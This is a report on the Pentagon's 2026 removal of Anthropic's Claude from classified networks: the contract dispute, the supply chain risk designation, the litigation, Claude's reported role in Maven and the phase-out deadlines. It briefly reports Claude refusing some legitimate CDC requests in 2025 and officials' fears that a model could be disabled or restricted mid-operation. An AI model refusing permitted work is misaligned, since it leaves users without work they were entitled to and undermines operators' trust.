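# Replacing Claude in the Pentagon's classified work, 2026

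## What was replaced, and why?

In 2026 the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense) replaced Claude, an AI model made by the San Francisco company Anthropic, with rival models on its classified computer networks. The Trump administration calls the department the Department of War, and this report keeps that name in quotations and case names. Pentagon officials praised Claude's abilities but objected to two conditions Anthropic set on its use. Anthropic would not let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, or for weapons that pick and attack targets with no human involved.

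By December 2026 the Pentagon no longer used Anthropic's tools, according to an October BBC report in Prensa Libre, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic was still fighting in court. It had won one ruling and lost another, and its request for a rehearing of the case it lost was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

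### Claude, and how it reached classified networks

Claude is a large language model, a program that learns patterns from very large amounts of text and then answers questions, summarises documents or writes code in reply to a typed request (a "prompt"). It can also act as an agent when given access to other software, working through a task without a person directing every step. The most capable large language models are called "frontier models". American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of versions Anthropic made for national security customers.

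A classified network is a government computer network that may hold secret information and is cut off from the public internet. People working on one can't reach Claude through a website, so a copy of the model has to run on machines inside the network. The Pentagon grades cloud services (computing rented on another company's machines) by Impact Level, based on how sensitive their data may be. Levels 4 and 5 cover unclassified material that still needs protection, and Level 6 covers data up to Secret. A responsible official must also sign an authority to operate, a written decision that a system's security risk is acceptable and that people may use it. Anthropic had passed several security checks before the dispute. The Pentagon's counterintelligence and security agency gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in June 2025 Claude received authorization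 for Levels 4 and 5.

Claude reaches military users through several companies. Anthropic trains a model and hands over a finished copy. A cloud provider hosts the copy, and both the provider and the Pentagon test it before anyone relies on it. A software company then builds the model into a product that analysts and officers already use. The best-known example is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which is used to gather and analyse intelligence and to support targeting. An officer who puts a question to Claude through Maven is using Palantir's product on a cloud company's machines, and has no direct dealings with Anthropic. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic cannot see the military's prompts, and cannot alter a model or shut it down after delivery. Upgrading a model requires replacing the whole model with a newly trained one.

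Anthropic passed its rules down the same chain. The companies whose platforms carried Claude agreed to a usage policy that lists what customers may not do with the model. The commercial version of Claude also has live safeguards that can intervene when a user seems to be doing harm. Claude Gov has only a monitor that records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot read and which do not affect the model's answers. The bans on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare were therefore only written promises, and the court found that Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them.

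The way a developer trains a model can lead it to decline certain requests. Government lawyers repeatedly cited a 2025 episode in which Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency. The agency was using the commercial version, and the court found no sign of malice and no complaint about how Anthropic fixed the problem. The episode is weak evidence about Claude Gov, but it does show why a military buyer might want more than a supplier's assurance that the model will answer.

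### Four awards, one model on the classified side

The Pentagon already had agreements with three of Anthropic's competitors when it decided to drop Claude. On 14 July 2025, its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced awards to four American developers: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Each award was worth up to $200 million, according to CDAO (2025), so the Pentagon could spend at most $800 million on all four, though each company could receive much less than its maximum. Anthropic's agreement ran for two years.

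The money was for "agentic" workflows, in which models carry out multi-step tasks. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) noted that the Pentagon named no specific missions, though it had earlier discussed using AI in intelligence analysis, campaigning, logistics and data collection.

In February 2026 Claude was the only AI model available in the military's classified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment*. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok were available only for unclassified work, although the four companies had equal standing on paper. A senior administration official conceded in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* that the other companies were "just behind" in specialised government uses and that replacing Claude quickly would be difficult.

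Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon, later described relying on a single model as a mistake in itself. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported his reasoning that any one developer may fall behind the others, leaving the military stuck with the weaker product. Anthropic did not depend on the Pentagon's money. Axios compared the contract's $200 million ceiling with the company's annual revenue of $14 billion.

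### From a contract clause to a ban

The dispute began with talks in autumn 2025 between the Pentagon and Anthropic about adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for using AI models on unclassified work. The portal opened on 9 December with Google's Gemini (Arroyo, 2025, *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform*). It is separate from the classified systems, so joining it does not give a model access to them.

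During those talks the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up all but two of its restrictions. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Michael and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language on those two points from 4 December to 4 March.

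On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand a general rule. In the Department of War's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services within 180 days, so that suppliers could not bar any legal use. He also wanted models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. The Pentagon pressed the same standard on OpenAI, Google and xAI. Its relations with Anthropic worsened in February over the use of Claude in the January operation that captured Venezuela's Nicolás Maduro.

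Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. According to an account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and described Anthropic's concerns as understandable, but added that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5:00 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

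Anthropic refused on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the company could not "in good conscience" agree. He also pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other treated it as essential.

At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave agencies that used it widely, such as the Pentagon, six months to do so. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation, a formal finding that buying from a company endangers national security, which allows the Pentagon to exclude that company. His post went further, forbidding any company that did business with the military to have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

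The formal determination followed on 3 March. It rested on two laws, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 ("Section 3252") and the Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and Anthropic had to challenge the use of each in a different court. The determination covered much less than Hegseth's post. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) read the letter that Anthropic received on 4 March as covering only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. On the morning of 4 March, after the determination had been signed, Michael wrote "we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about the latest draft contract.

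The deal never came, and Pentagon units and contractors entered the phase-out, the period in which they had to stop using Anthropic's products. The Pentagon's chief information officer could grant an exemption to keep using Claude for a critical task that had no alternative.

### Why neither side gave way

The Pentagon saw the dispute as one about command. It would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command" by restricting lawful use of a critical capability, according to a statement reported by O'Brien and Toropin (2026) in *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*. On this view, Congress writes the law, elected leaders direct the armed forces within it, and a company that adds its own limits takes some of that authority without being elected. In an interview transcript published by CDR Salamander (2026) in *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War*,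 Michael compared Claude to an aircraft, saying that Boeing and Lockheed do not tell the Pentagon where it may fly the planes it buys.

Practical difficulties strengthen the argument. Terms like "mass surveillance" and "fully autonomous" have unclear boundaries, and an official told Axios that it was unworkable for the Pentagon to negotiate individual uses with a supplier or risk Claude blocking one without warning. Michael's example was a Chinese hypersonic missile that leaves an operator two minutes to respond. He recalled asking Anthropic what should happen then and being told to call the company. Anthropic denies the exchange. Michael says 20 people heard it, and in a court declaration he described a meeting on 4 December 2025 at which Anthropic's leaders spoke of real-time calls to authorise exceptions. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence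 that Anthropic had sought any say over operations beyond the usage policy. The story remains one side's recollection, but whether or not it is accurate, a commander with one model on the network and a contract that leaves some lawful uses open to dispute has reason to want the dispute settled beforehand.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that sided with the Pentagon, made a similar distinction in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026). He argued that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but that a supplier of mission-critical AI creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses.

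Anthropic accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions. Amodei wrote that the company had never objected to a particular operation and that, to its knowledge, its two exceptions had not held back the military's use of Claude. He gave a different reason for each exception. On surveillance, he argued that the law has not kept up with the technology. The government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but a powerful model can automatically combine them into a picture of anyone's life, and can do so for the whole population. Because the law still allows this, a promise to stay within the law would not prevent it.

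Amodei wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" one day, but that current models were too unreliable to run them and would put soldiers and civilians at risk. Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon on research to improve them, but by his account the Pentagon did not accept. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who once led the Pentagon's AI initiative, called the company's limits "reasonable" and judged that large language models were not ready for national security settings, above all for fully autonomous weapons, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump orders all federal agencies to phase out use of Anthropic technology*.

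The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in either use and would act only within the law. That made the gap look small, and the March drafts suggest that the negotiators thought so too. But if the Pentagon never meant to do these things, the exceptions would have barely constrained it, and its refusal to put them in writing gave Anthropic a reason to insist on them. Anthropic's argument is stronger on surveillance than on weapons. An "any lawful use" clause plainly permits the bulk analysis of purchased data that Amodei described. But the Pentagon can test for itself whether a model is reliable enough for a weapon, and it already evaluated each new Claude model before approving it for operational use, so it could fairly answer that the user should make that judgement.

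The Pentagon could have ended the contract and bought elsewhere without finding that Anthropic was dangerous, and Amodei had offered more than once to help with the move. Michael made the security case in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation, and that the Pentagon would be running a "black box" under the control of a hostile party. He attributed the growth of that risk to the company's insistence on its terms, its supposed demand for an approval role, and its conduct in the press during the talks. These are mostly reasons to distrust a business partner, and the two courts disagreed on whether they also amount to a supply chain risk in the legal sense.

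## Which classified work relied on Claude?

When Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of an operation, he assumed that operations depended on it, and to some extent they did. Analysts and planners used Claude on classified networks, chiefly through Palantir's software, and those networks had no comparable model to replace it. But most of what outsiders know about that work comes from Anthropic, officials' interviews and anonymous sources. The Pentagon has published no account of what Claude did in any particular operation.

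In his February statement, Amodei listed the main uses as intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation, operational planning and cyber operations. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened its California lawsuit, adds that Claude could complete complex software projects for offensive and defensive cyber operations, and could look for vulnerabilities in code.

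### How Claude arrived

In June 2024, Amazon Web Services, the cloud provider, began offering two versions of Claude in a marketplace reserved for American intelligence agencies, according to Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government*. Anthropic loosened its usage policy to let selected agencies use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, for example to get early warning of military activity. It kept its bans on designing or using weapons and on malicious cyber operations.

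Palantir made it possible to use Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks in November 2024. The company sells an Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP), software that connects language models to a customer's own data and tools. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that a partnership with Anthropic and Amazon let AIP customers run Claude in a Palantir environment with Impact Level 6 accreditation. In a press release reprinted by TechPowerUp (2024), Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, called the company the first industry partner to bring Claude to classified environments.

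Claude reached the classified networks in 2024, when the military obtained it through contractors. Some accounts date its arrival to July 2025, but that is when Anthropic received its first direct agreement with the Pentagon's AI office. In announcing that award, Anthropic described Claude as already part of "mission workflows on classified networks" through Palantir. The award funded work to identify further uses and build prototypes. It is less clear when Maven's users first worked with Claude, because the November 2024 announcement shows only that the model was available on an accredited platform.

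Between those two dates, Anthropic adapted the model into Claude Gov, using feedback from national security agencies. The agencies wanted it to be better at handling classified material, working in certain languages and analyzing cybersecurity data. According to the complaint, Claude Gov also refuses fewer requests about classified documents, military operations and threats than the civilian version.

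### Why the rivals were absent

Anthropic's lead over Google, OpenAI and xAI in classified work came partly from an earlier start. By its own account, it was building partnerships and seeking government approvals from 2023. Ma (2026), in *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*, reported Michael's further explanation that Anthropic was "deeply embedded" in the department, while its competitors had been slower to send engineers to work alongside customers.

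Contracts were another obstacle. OpenAI's spokesperson said that classified work would need a new or modified agreement, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma*, and the Pentagon was insisting on "all lawful use" in any such agreement. But contract terms can't fully explain the absence of other models, because a source told Axios that xAI had already accepted that condition at every level of classification, and its model was still missing. Michael later said that classified systems take "a lot of work to integrate on", so he could not simply turn on a few other models.

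Some sources describe Claude's position more cautiously. Fortune's *Emil Michael, the Silicon Valley exec turned Trump official* (2026) called it "one of the few" large language systems with clearance for certain classified environments, and Anthropic's own lawyers wrote that it was "reportedly" the only frontier model there. Both descriptions can be true if some classified networks also ran older or smaller language models, because the claim that Claude was alone applies only to frontier models.

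### What happens inside Maven

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to military users, beginning with the analysis of drone video. Google withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over. The project led to software called the Maven Smart System. The fullest public description of it is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. That description draws on unpublished Palantir documents, public demonstrations and *Project Maven*, a book by the journalist Katrina Manson.

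Maven first gathers data that used to sit in separate systems and puts them on one map. The data include drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and written documents. At Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed the project, said that before such software his people spent about 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing them.

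Computer-vision models then search the imagery. These specialised programs recognise objects such as vehicles and are unrelated to Claude. When one finds a possible target, a yellow box appears around the object on the user's screen, and a human analyst checks the label.

Claude worked on the information around those detections and powered several AIP tools that CSIS describes. Maven Threads lets users analyse documents they upload. Maven Agent Studio gives them assistants that can draw on their organisation's information, and Maven Logic lets people who can't program build small functions that use a language model. In a 2023 demonstration with an invented scenario, before Claude was available on the platform, Palantir showed an analyst asking about battlefield conditions in plain English and receiving information and possible courses of action. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer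 for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Manson that language models can also find patterns over time in thousands of detections.

An anonymous source with direct knowledge of Claude's military role described more modest everyday work. According to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*, Claude was mainly used to summarise large numbers of intelligence reports and find relevant information faster than an analyst could. Maven also has a language-model tool for looking up the rules on sharing intelligence with allies, a notoriously slow process.

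The evidence that Claude ranked targets is much weaker than the evidence that it summarised material and assisted with research. The Washington Post's sources said Maven provided real-time targeting and prioritised targets. According to The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*, the Post reported that the system suggested hundreds of targets with exact coordinates. Both accounts describe Maven as a whole, of which Claude is one part. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026), drawing on the work of Shashank Joshi of The Economist, argued that Claude does not recommend targets directly, but helps Maven's other modules work together and serves as a sophisticated interface for the user. CSIS credits a "recommendation algorithm" with ranking the aircraft or weapons that could carry out a strike, and does not connect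 it with a language model.

People make decisions at several points in this process. As Joshi describes it, a commander asks for options, and intelligence staff build a database of possible targets and a list of places, such as schools, that forces must not strike. A specialist matches targets with munitions, and a lawyer advises the commander on the consequences. Planners turn the result into a war plan, which operations staff use to write orders for the units that will fly. Within Maven, the user selects a target, compares the available ways to strike it by time, distance and fuel, and gives the order. Pentagon policy requires humans to select every target. Claude could still influence the choice, because a summary that leaves out an important report changes what the person choosing the target knows.

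Maven would have kept working without Claude. Its tools for combining data and assessing bomb damage are older than any large language model, which is why Defense One calls Claude an add-on. The best-known measurement of Maven's value also predates Claude's arrival. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a celebrated targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war, with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. Manson quotes an unnamed official who credited the language models with making targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision, but no published test supports the fivefold figure.

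Engineers may also have used Anthropic's coding tools to write and test Maven's own software. CSIS raises this possibility, but neither the government nor its contractors have confirmed it. On 9 March, days after the formal finding against Anthropic, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a program of record, with a lasting place in the budget. Engineers therefore had to replace one model inside a platform that the military meant to keep, a problem covered in the later account of Claude's removal.

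### The capture of Maduro

American forces captured Nicolás Maduro on 3 January 2026 in an operation that included bombing several sites in Caracas. The Wall Street Journal reported in February that the military had used Claude in the operation through Palantir, citing people familiar with the matter. To Vima republished the report. Two sources gave the same account in Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid*. The Pentagon declined to comment to the Journal, and Anthropic would not discuss any specific operation. Reuters could not immediately verify the Journal's report. None of these accounts describes the task Claude performed, and CSIS refers only to an unspecified Palantir system, which may not have been Maven.

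Michael then came close to confirming it himself. In his memorandum of 2 March, he complained that during active military operations Anthropic's leaders had "questioned the use of their technology in our warfighting systems". He did not name the operation, but in interviews that week he linked the complaint to the Maduro raid. He told Pirate Wires (2026) that a senior Anthropic executive had asked Palantir how the raid used Claude, and had implied that Anthropic might withdraw the software or add a safeguard if it disapproved. A Palantir executive alerted the Pentagon. Michael said on the All-In podcast that he took the matter to Hegseth, and that it was a "whoa moment" for the department's leaders, who realised how much they depended on one supplier, with no alternative.

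Amodei denied to Hegseth that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir or gone beyond routine conversations, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026). The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found nothing in the government's record to show whether the executive's question was about Claude's ability to do the task or the morality of the operation. Michael identified no step that Anthropic took to stop the use, and the government did not dispute that Amodei had told the Pentagon he had no objection to the use. The court record therefore supports the claim that someone asked a question, but not that anyone made a threat.

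Michael's statements leave it unclear what Claude did in the operation. He told Pirate Wires that the terms he found when he took over the AI portfolio in August 2025 barred the military from using Claude to plan kinetic strikes, meaning attacks with weapons such as bombs and missiles. Yet in the memorandum he described the use that Anthropic had questioned as "clearly permitted" under Anthropic's terms with the main contractor. Either the terms had changed by January, or the military used Claude for something other than planning strikes. The court found that by January the policy for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations, any of which could have contributed to a raid.

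### The war with Iran

The United States and Israel began striking Iran on 28 February, the day after Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude. The six-month phase-out allowed the military to keep using Claude, and sources familiar with the military's use of AI told CBS News in March that it was doing so. The Washington Post's account was based on three people familiar with Maven, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to U.S. campaign in Iran*. NPR's *Anthropic sues the Trump administration over 'supply chain risk' label* (2026) repeated the Wall Street Journal's reports on both Venezuela and Iran but said NPR had not independently confirmed them.

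Officials who spoke on the record talked about AI in general. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said AI helped his planners do hours or days of work in seconds. His statement fits the anonymous reports about Claude, but it would be equally true of computer vision and Maven's older tools.

Nobody has published a figure for how many targets Claude played a part in, and the published totals count American strikes. Central Command put the total at 1,000 on the opening day and more than 13,000 by 9 April, according to Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare*. The White House gave the same total for the first 38 days, or about 340 targets a day, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. That total included more than 2,000 command-and-control targets and 1,500 air defence targets. Mark Montgomery, a retired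 admiral at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, estimated to CBS News in March that roughly 1,000 potential targets were being processed a day and that the military was striking most of them. His estimate is higher, but he is an outside expert and was speaking early in the war, when the pace may have been faster.

CSIS wrote that Maven helped the military strike ten times as many targets in the first 24 hours as it could have before. Even if that is right, the comparison is with a time before Maven existed, so it can't show how much of the increase came from Claude.

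One of the strikes hit a girls' school in the Iranian town of Minab, killing 175 people, according to Defense One. The New York Times reported that the Pentagon's preliminary investigation found the building had once been part of a neighbouring Iranian military base and was fenced off sometime between 2013 and 2016. The Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change, and the school became a target. Defense One's account of the findings does not attribute any part of the error to Claude or Maven. The publication's own inference is that Maven moved faster than people could check the data.

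### Nuclear, missile defence and cyber systems

In early March the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, ordered commanders to remove Anthropic's products from every Pentagon system and network. CBS News, which obtained the order, reported that it would affect key systems, including those for nuclear weapons, ballistic missile defence and cyber warfare. The order does not show that Claude was running in all three, because a blanket ban applies to a system whether or not the product is there. Commanders would have to check the most sensitive systems even if they expected to find nothing.

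Amodei listed cyber operations among Claude's existing uses, so it is reasonable to think the order had practical consequences there. Anthropic said in February that the military was allowed to use its models for missile defence, but this doesn't show that the military did so.

The public evidence of Claude's use in nuclear work concerns civilian agencies. In July 2025, Anthropic announced that the Department of Energy's Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory would expand its staff's access to Claude, partly for research on nuclear deterrence. After Trump's order, the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the same department, told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's AI. Laboratory research is very different from operating the systems that control nuclear weapons, and there is no public evidence that those systems use Claude.

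### What the Pentagon has not disclosed

The Pentagon has not published how many people used Claude on its classified networks. Maven reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. Palantir says the number has doubled every six months, and CSIS extrapolated from that claim to about 80,000 users in 2026. This estimate counts everyone with access to Maven, including people who may never have opened a tool that relied on Claude.

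Anthropic could not supply the number either. In February, Axios's sources disagreed about how well the company could see what the military did with its model. The court later settled the question by finding that Anthropic lacked access.

There is also no public list of the systems that contained Claude or the contracts that the removal order affected. Contractors had built the model into their products "to various degrees", in the court's words, and some had used Anthropic's technology to make products that did not necessarily contain Claude.

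## When did the six months begin and end?

The six months began on 27 February 2026, when Trump and Hegseth announced the phase-out, and ran to 27 August. The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, then set two later deadlines in internal memos, first 2 September and then 29 September. The Pentagon announced no new six-month period in May, although some short summaries of a Bloomberg report from that month gave that impression.

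| Date in 2026 | What happened | Deadline for removing Claude |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | Trump and Hegseth announce a six-month phase-out | 27 August |
| 6 March | Davies gives Pentagon units and contractors 180 days | 2 September |
| 2 April | Davies issues a second memo, which restarts the 180 days | 29 September |
| 1 May | The Pentagon announces agreements with other AI suppliers | No new deadline |
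| 21 May | Bloomberg reports that the Pentagon is testing rival models | No new deadline |
| 9 July | The Air Force Research Laboratory writes to its contractors | 1 September, for those contractors only |

### What happened in May

On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with several companies to use their models on classified networks. On 21 May Bloomberg reported that 25 "power users", people who already relied heavily on military AI tools, were trying out possible replacements for Claude, including models from OpenAI and Google.

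*Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic*, a Bloomberg story reprinted by the Malaysian newspaper The Star, mentions the six months in one sentence of background. It reports that the Pentagon gave itself that time to wind down its use of Anthropic's products "following the split with Anthropic", which happened in February. A senior official told Bloomberg that the tests of rival models had begun three days after Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, which puts their start at 2 March. When the story appeared, 83 days of the six months had passed.

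A summary of the story could get the deadline wrong. The news was the testing, so a short version might keep the testing and the six months but leave out the words about the split, as in "the Pentagon is testing rivals to Claude and plans to replace it within six months". A reader who counted from the May date above that sentence would put the deadline at about 21 November, weeks after the Pentagon said it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

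Other details in the story may have made the timetable sound new. The official asked for anonymity to discuss initiatives the Pentagon had not yet made public. Michael told Bloomberg Television that day that talks with Anthropic were on hold because of its legal challenge, and that the Pentagon was ready to move on to other suppliers. But he was describing a decision the Pentagon had already made. On the evening the original deadline was set, Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026) reported that Hegseth's post gave Anthropic six months to hand over its services to another provider.

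### From six months to 180 days

Trump and Hegseth each mentioned six months on 27 February, but neither gave a calendar date. Hegseth wrote that Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for "no more than six months", which left units free to finish sooner.

Contractors did not get six months, because Hegseth's post banned them from dealing with Anthropic, effective immediately. The law firm Wiley noted in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* that this seemed to conflict with the six months given to the Pentagon. Taken literally, the post required Palantir to cut its ties with Anthropic at once, while military users went on using Claude through Palantir's software.

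Davies's first memo removed that conflict by giving contractors and Pentagon units the same 180 days. She addressed it to senior Pentagon leaders, the commanders of the combatant commands (the headquarters that run military operations) and the directors of defence agencies. The memo covered software already in use, and according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, units also had to take Anthropic's products off the lists and markets that help the department buy technology. She wanted the ban written into all current and future defence contracts.

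The memo restricted contractors less than Hegseth's post did. CBS News reported that companies had to stop using Anthropic's products on work related to Pentagon contracts, which left their other business unaffected. Davies justified the order by writing that Anthropic's AI "presents an unacceptable supply chain risk" in all the department's systems and networks. She warned that adversaries could exploit vulnerabilities, with potentially catastrophic results for troops.

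The deadline moved because Davies started counting a week later. Changing six months to 180 days made almost no difference, because the six months from 27 February to 27 August contain 181 days. Davies dated the memo 6 March and sent it to senior leaders on Monday 9 March, according to CBS News. The Hill's *Military commanders given deadline to remove Anthropic products from systems* (2026) gave contractors' deadline as 2 September, which is 180 days after 6 March. The court dated the memo 5 March, which would make the deadline 1 September, but the news reports and the later Pentagon correspondence fit 6 March better.

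### Why Davies wrote a second memo

On 2 April Davies issued a second memo giving everyone another 180 days, until 29 September. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* first reported the memo and the new deadline in July. An official website where contractors report their compliance confirmed the 29 September date.

Breaking Defense compared the two memos and found them almost word-for-word identical. The second therefore appears to have covered the same Pentagon units and contractors and ordered the same removal. Apart from the new date, the one key difference was that Davies no longer called Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk".

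The likely reason is a court order that took effect the same day. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. Her *Preliminary Injunction Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) barred the Pentagon from issuing or maintaining any instruction that carried out Hegseth's post or the designation under Section 3252. She delayed the order for seven days, so it took effect on 2 April, as the law firm Kilpatrick noted in *Anthropic Granted Preliminary Injunction by Federal Court Regarding “Supply Chain Risk” Designation*.

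Lin wrote that the Pentagon could still move from Claude to other AI providers, provided it did so lawfully. The March memo was hard to defend under the injunction because Davies had based Claude's removal on the finding that Lin had just blocked. A memo that ordered the same removal without mentioning that finding looked more like an ordinary change of supplier.

The government's report to the court in early April supports this explanation. Mayrell (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Blacklisting Blocked, For Now* that the government told Lin it had withdrawn earlier guidance restricting Anthropic. According to MLex's *US says it's in compliance with injunction blocking Anthropic risk designation* (2026), the government listed a 2 April Pentagon memo to senior leaders among its steps to comply. It added that the department would "continue to transition from Anthropic to other AI providers". Davies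 probably withdrew her March order and reissued it without the blocked finding.

Some doubt remains because neither summary names the author of the 2 April memo or describes its contents, and the Pentagon could have sent leaders a separate notice about the injunction that day. The Pentagon did not answer Breaking Defense's request for comment.

The injunction also does not explain why Davies restarted the count, because Lin's order did not address the length of a transition. Davies could have kept 2 September as the end date in the new memo. Restarting the 180 days gave units and contractors 27 more days. The Pentagon may have wanted the extra time, or Davies may have reused the old text with a new date.

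The Pentagon dropped the phrase without changing its mind about Anthropic. Lin's injunction did not cover the second designation, under the Supply Chain Security Act, so that designation remained in force. According to Vincent, Michael told an audience in September that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk under that law.

The old wording also stayed in use. In April, the defence contractor General Atomics told its suppliers that Davies had identified Anthropic's products as an unacceptable supply chain risk and required their removal within 180 days (*GA Supplier Notification Regarding Anthropic*, 2026). The phrase matches the March memo, but the notice gave neither the memo's date nor a calendar deadline, so a supplier could reasonably have counted to either 2 September or 29 September.

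### Who had to meet which deadline

The six months never applied to most civilian agencies. Trump had told them to stop using Claude at once, and several blocked it within hours or days. Lin's injunction then suspended Trump's order. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys technology for much of the government, withdrew its own ban and restored Anthropic's products.

The injunction also suspended Hegseth's post, so his deadline had no legal force when it arrived. Lin issued her final ruling on 27 August, the day the six months ran out. She threw out the Section 3252 designation and Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. If Davies did withdraw her March memo, the 2 September deadline had lapsed too, leaving 29 September as the deadline for the Pentagon as a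 whole.

Parts of the Pentagon then set their own dates for contractors. The Air Force did not issue its order carrying out Davies's directive until 21 May, seven weeks after her second memo. Bloomberg's story ran the same day by coincidence, but the order did not become public until Breaking Defense described it in July. The order was less than a page long and gave no reason for the delay.

The Air Force Research Laboratory wrote to its contractors on 9 July, asking them to report any use of Anthropic's products by 1 August and to remove them by 1 September. It said it needed the four weeks before the new deadline of 29 September to process paperwork and change contracts. The laboratory's 1 September date is easy to confuse with the old deadline of 2 September.

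Contractors elsewhere received different dates. In mid-July *DoW’s Anthropic Ban Goes Live* (2026), a client note from the law firm Mayer Brown, reported that agencies, and even offices within one agency, were sending requests with different deadlines and scopes. Main contractors were also writing their own versions for subcontractors, so a company with several customers might receive several conflicting requests in a week.

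By then the Pentagon was relying on the Supply Chain Security Act designation, which contractors had to follow through specific clauses in their contracts. Mayer Brown found that some requests went further than those clauses required, and that some of the contracts involved lacked the relevant clause. It advised companies to check who had sent each request and which contract it covered before promising to remove anything. A contractor who named a date in July might therefore have been giving a customer's deadline rather than a Pentagon-wide one.

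For more than three months after Davies signed the second memo, the only public deadlines were Hegseth's six months and the 180 days in her first memo. Officials were working to the later date in the second memo. Harici's *Pentagon to fully purge Anthropic AI from systems by end of September* reported that Michael had told Breitbart the removal would finish by the end of September. He repeated that target to reporters on 10 September. He was describing the schedule that Davies had set in April, but to anyone counting from February, he seemed to be admitting to a delay of about a month.

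The confusion continued after the Pentagon said it had stopped using Anthropic's products. Citing the BBC's report of 5 October, the South Korean journalist 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, wrote that the Pentagon had planned to finish by the end of August and was about two months late. In Spain, Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026) said the Pentagon had missed Hegseth's deadline by more than a month, and its headline said nobody had explained the delay.

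The Spanish figure is closer. The BBC's report appeared 39 days after 27 August, and Davies's two memos account for 33 of those days. The report came only six days after 29 September, and its date does not show exactly when the Pentagon stopped using Claude. But Hegseth had promised a transition of no more than six months, and the Pentagon was still removing Claude in September. Qué! also had reason to complain about the lack of an explanation, since the public learned of the new deadline from a leaked memo.

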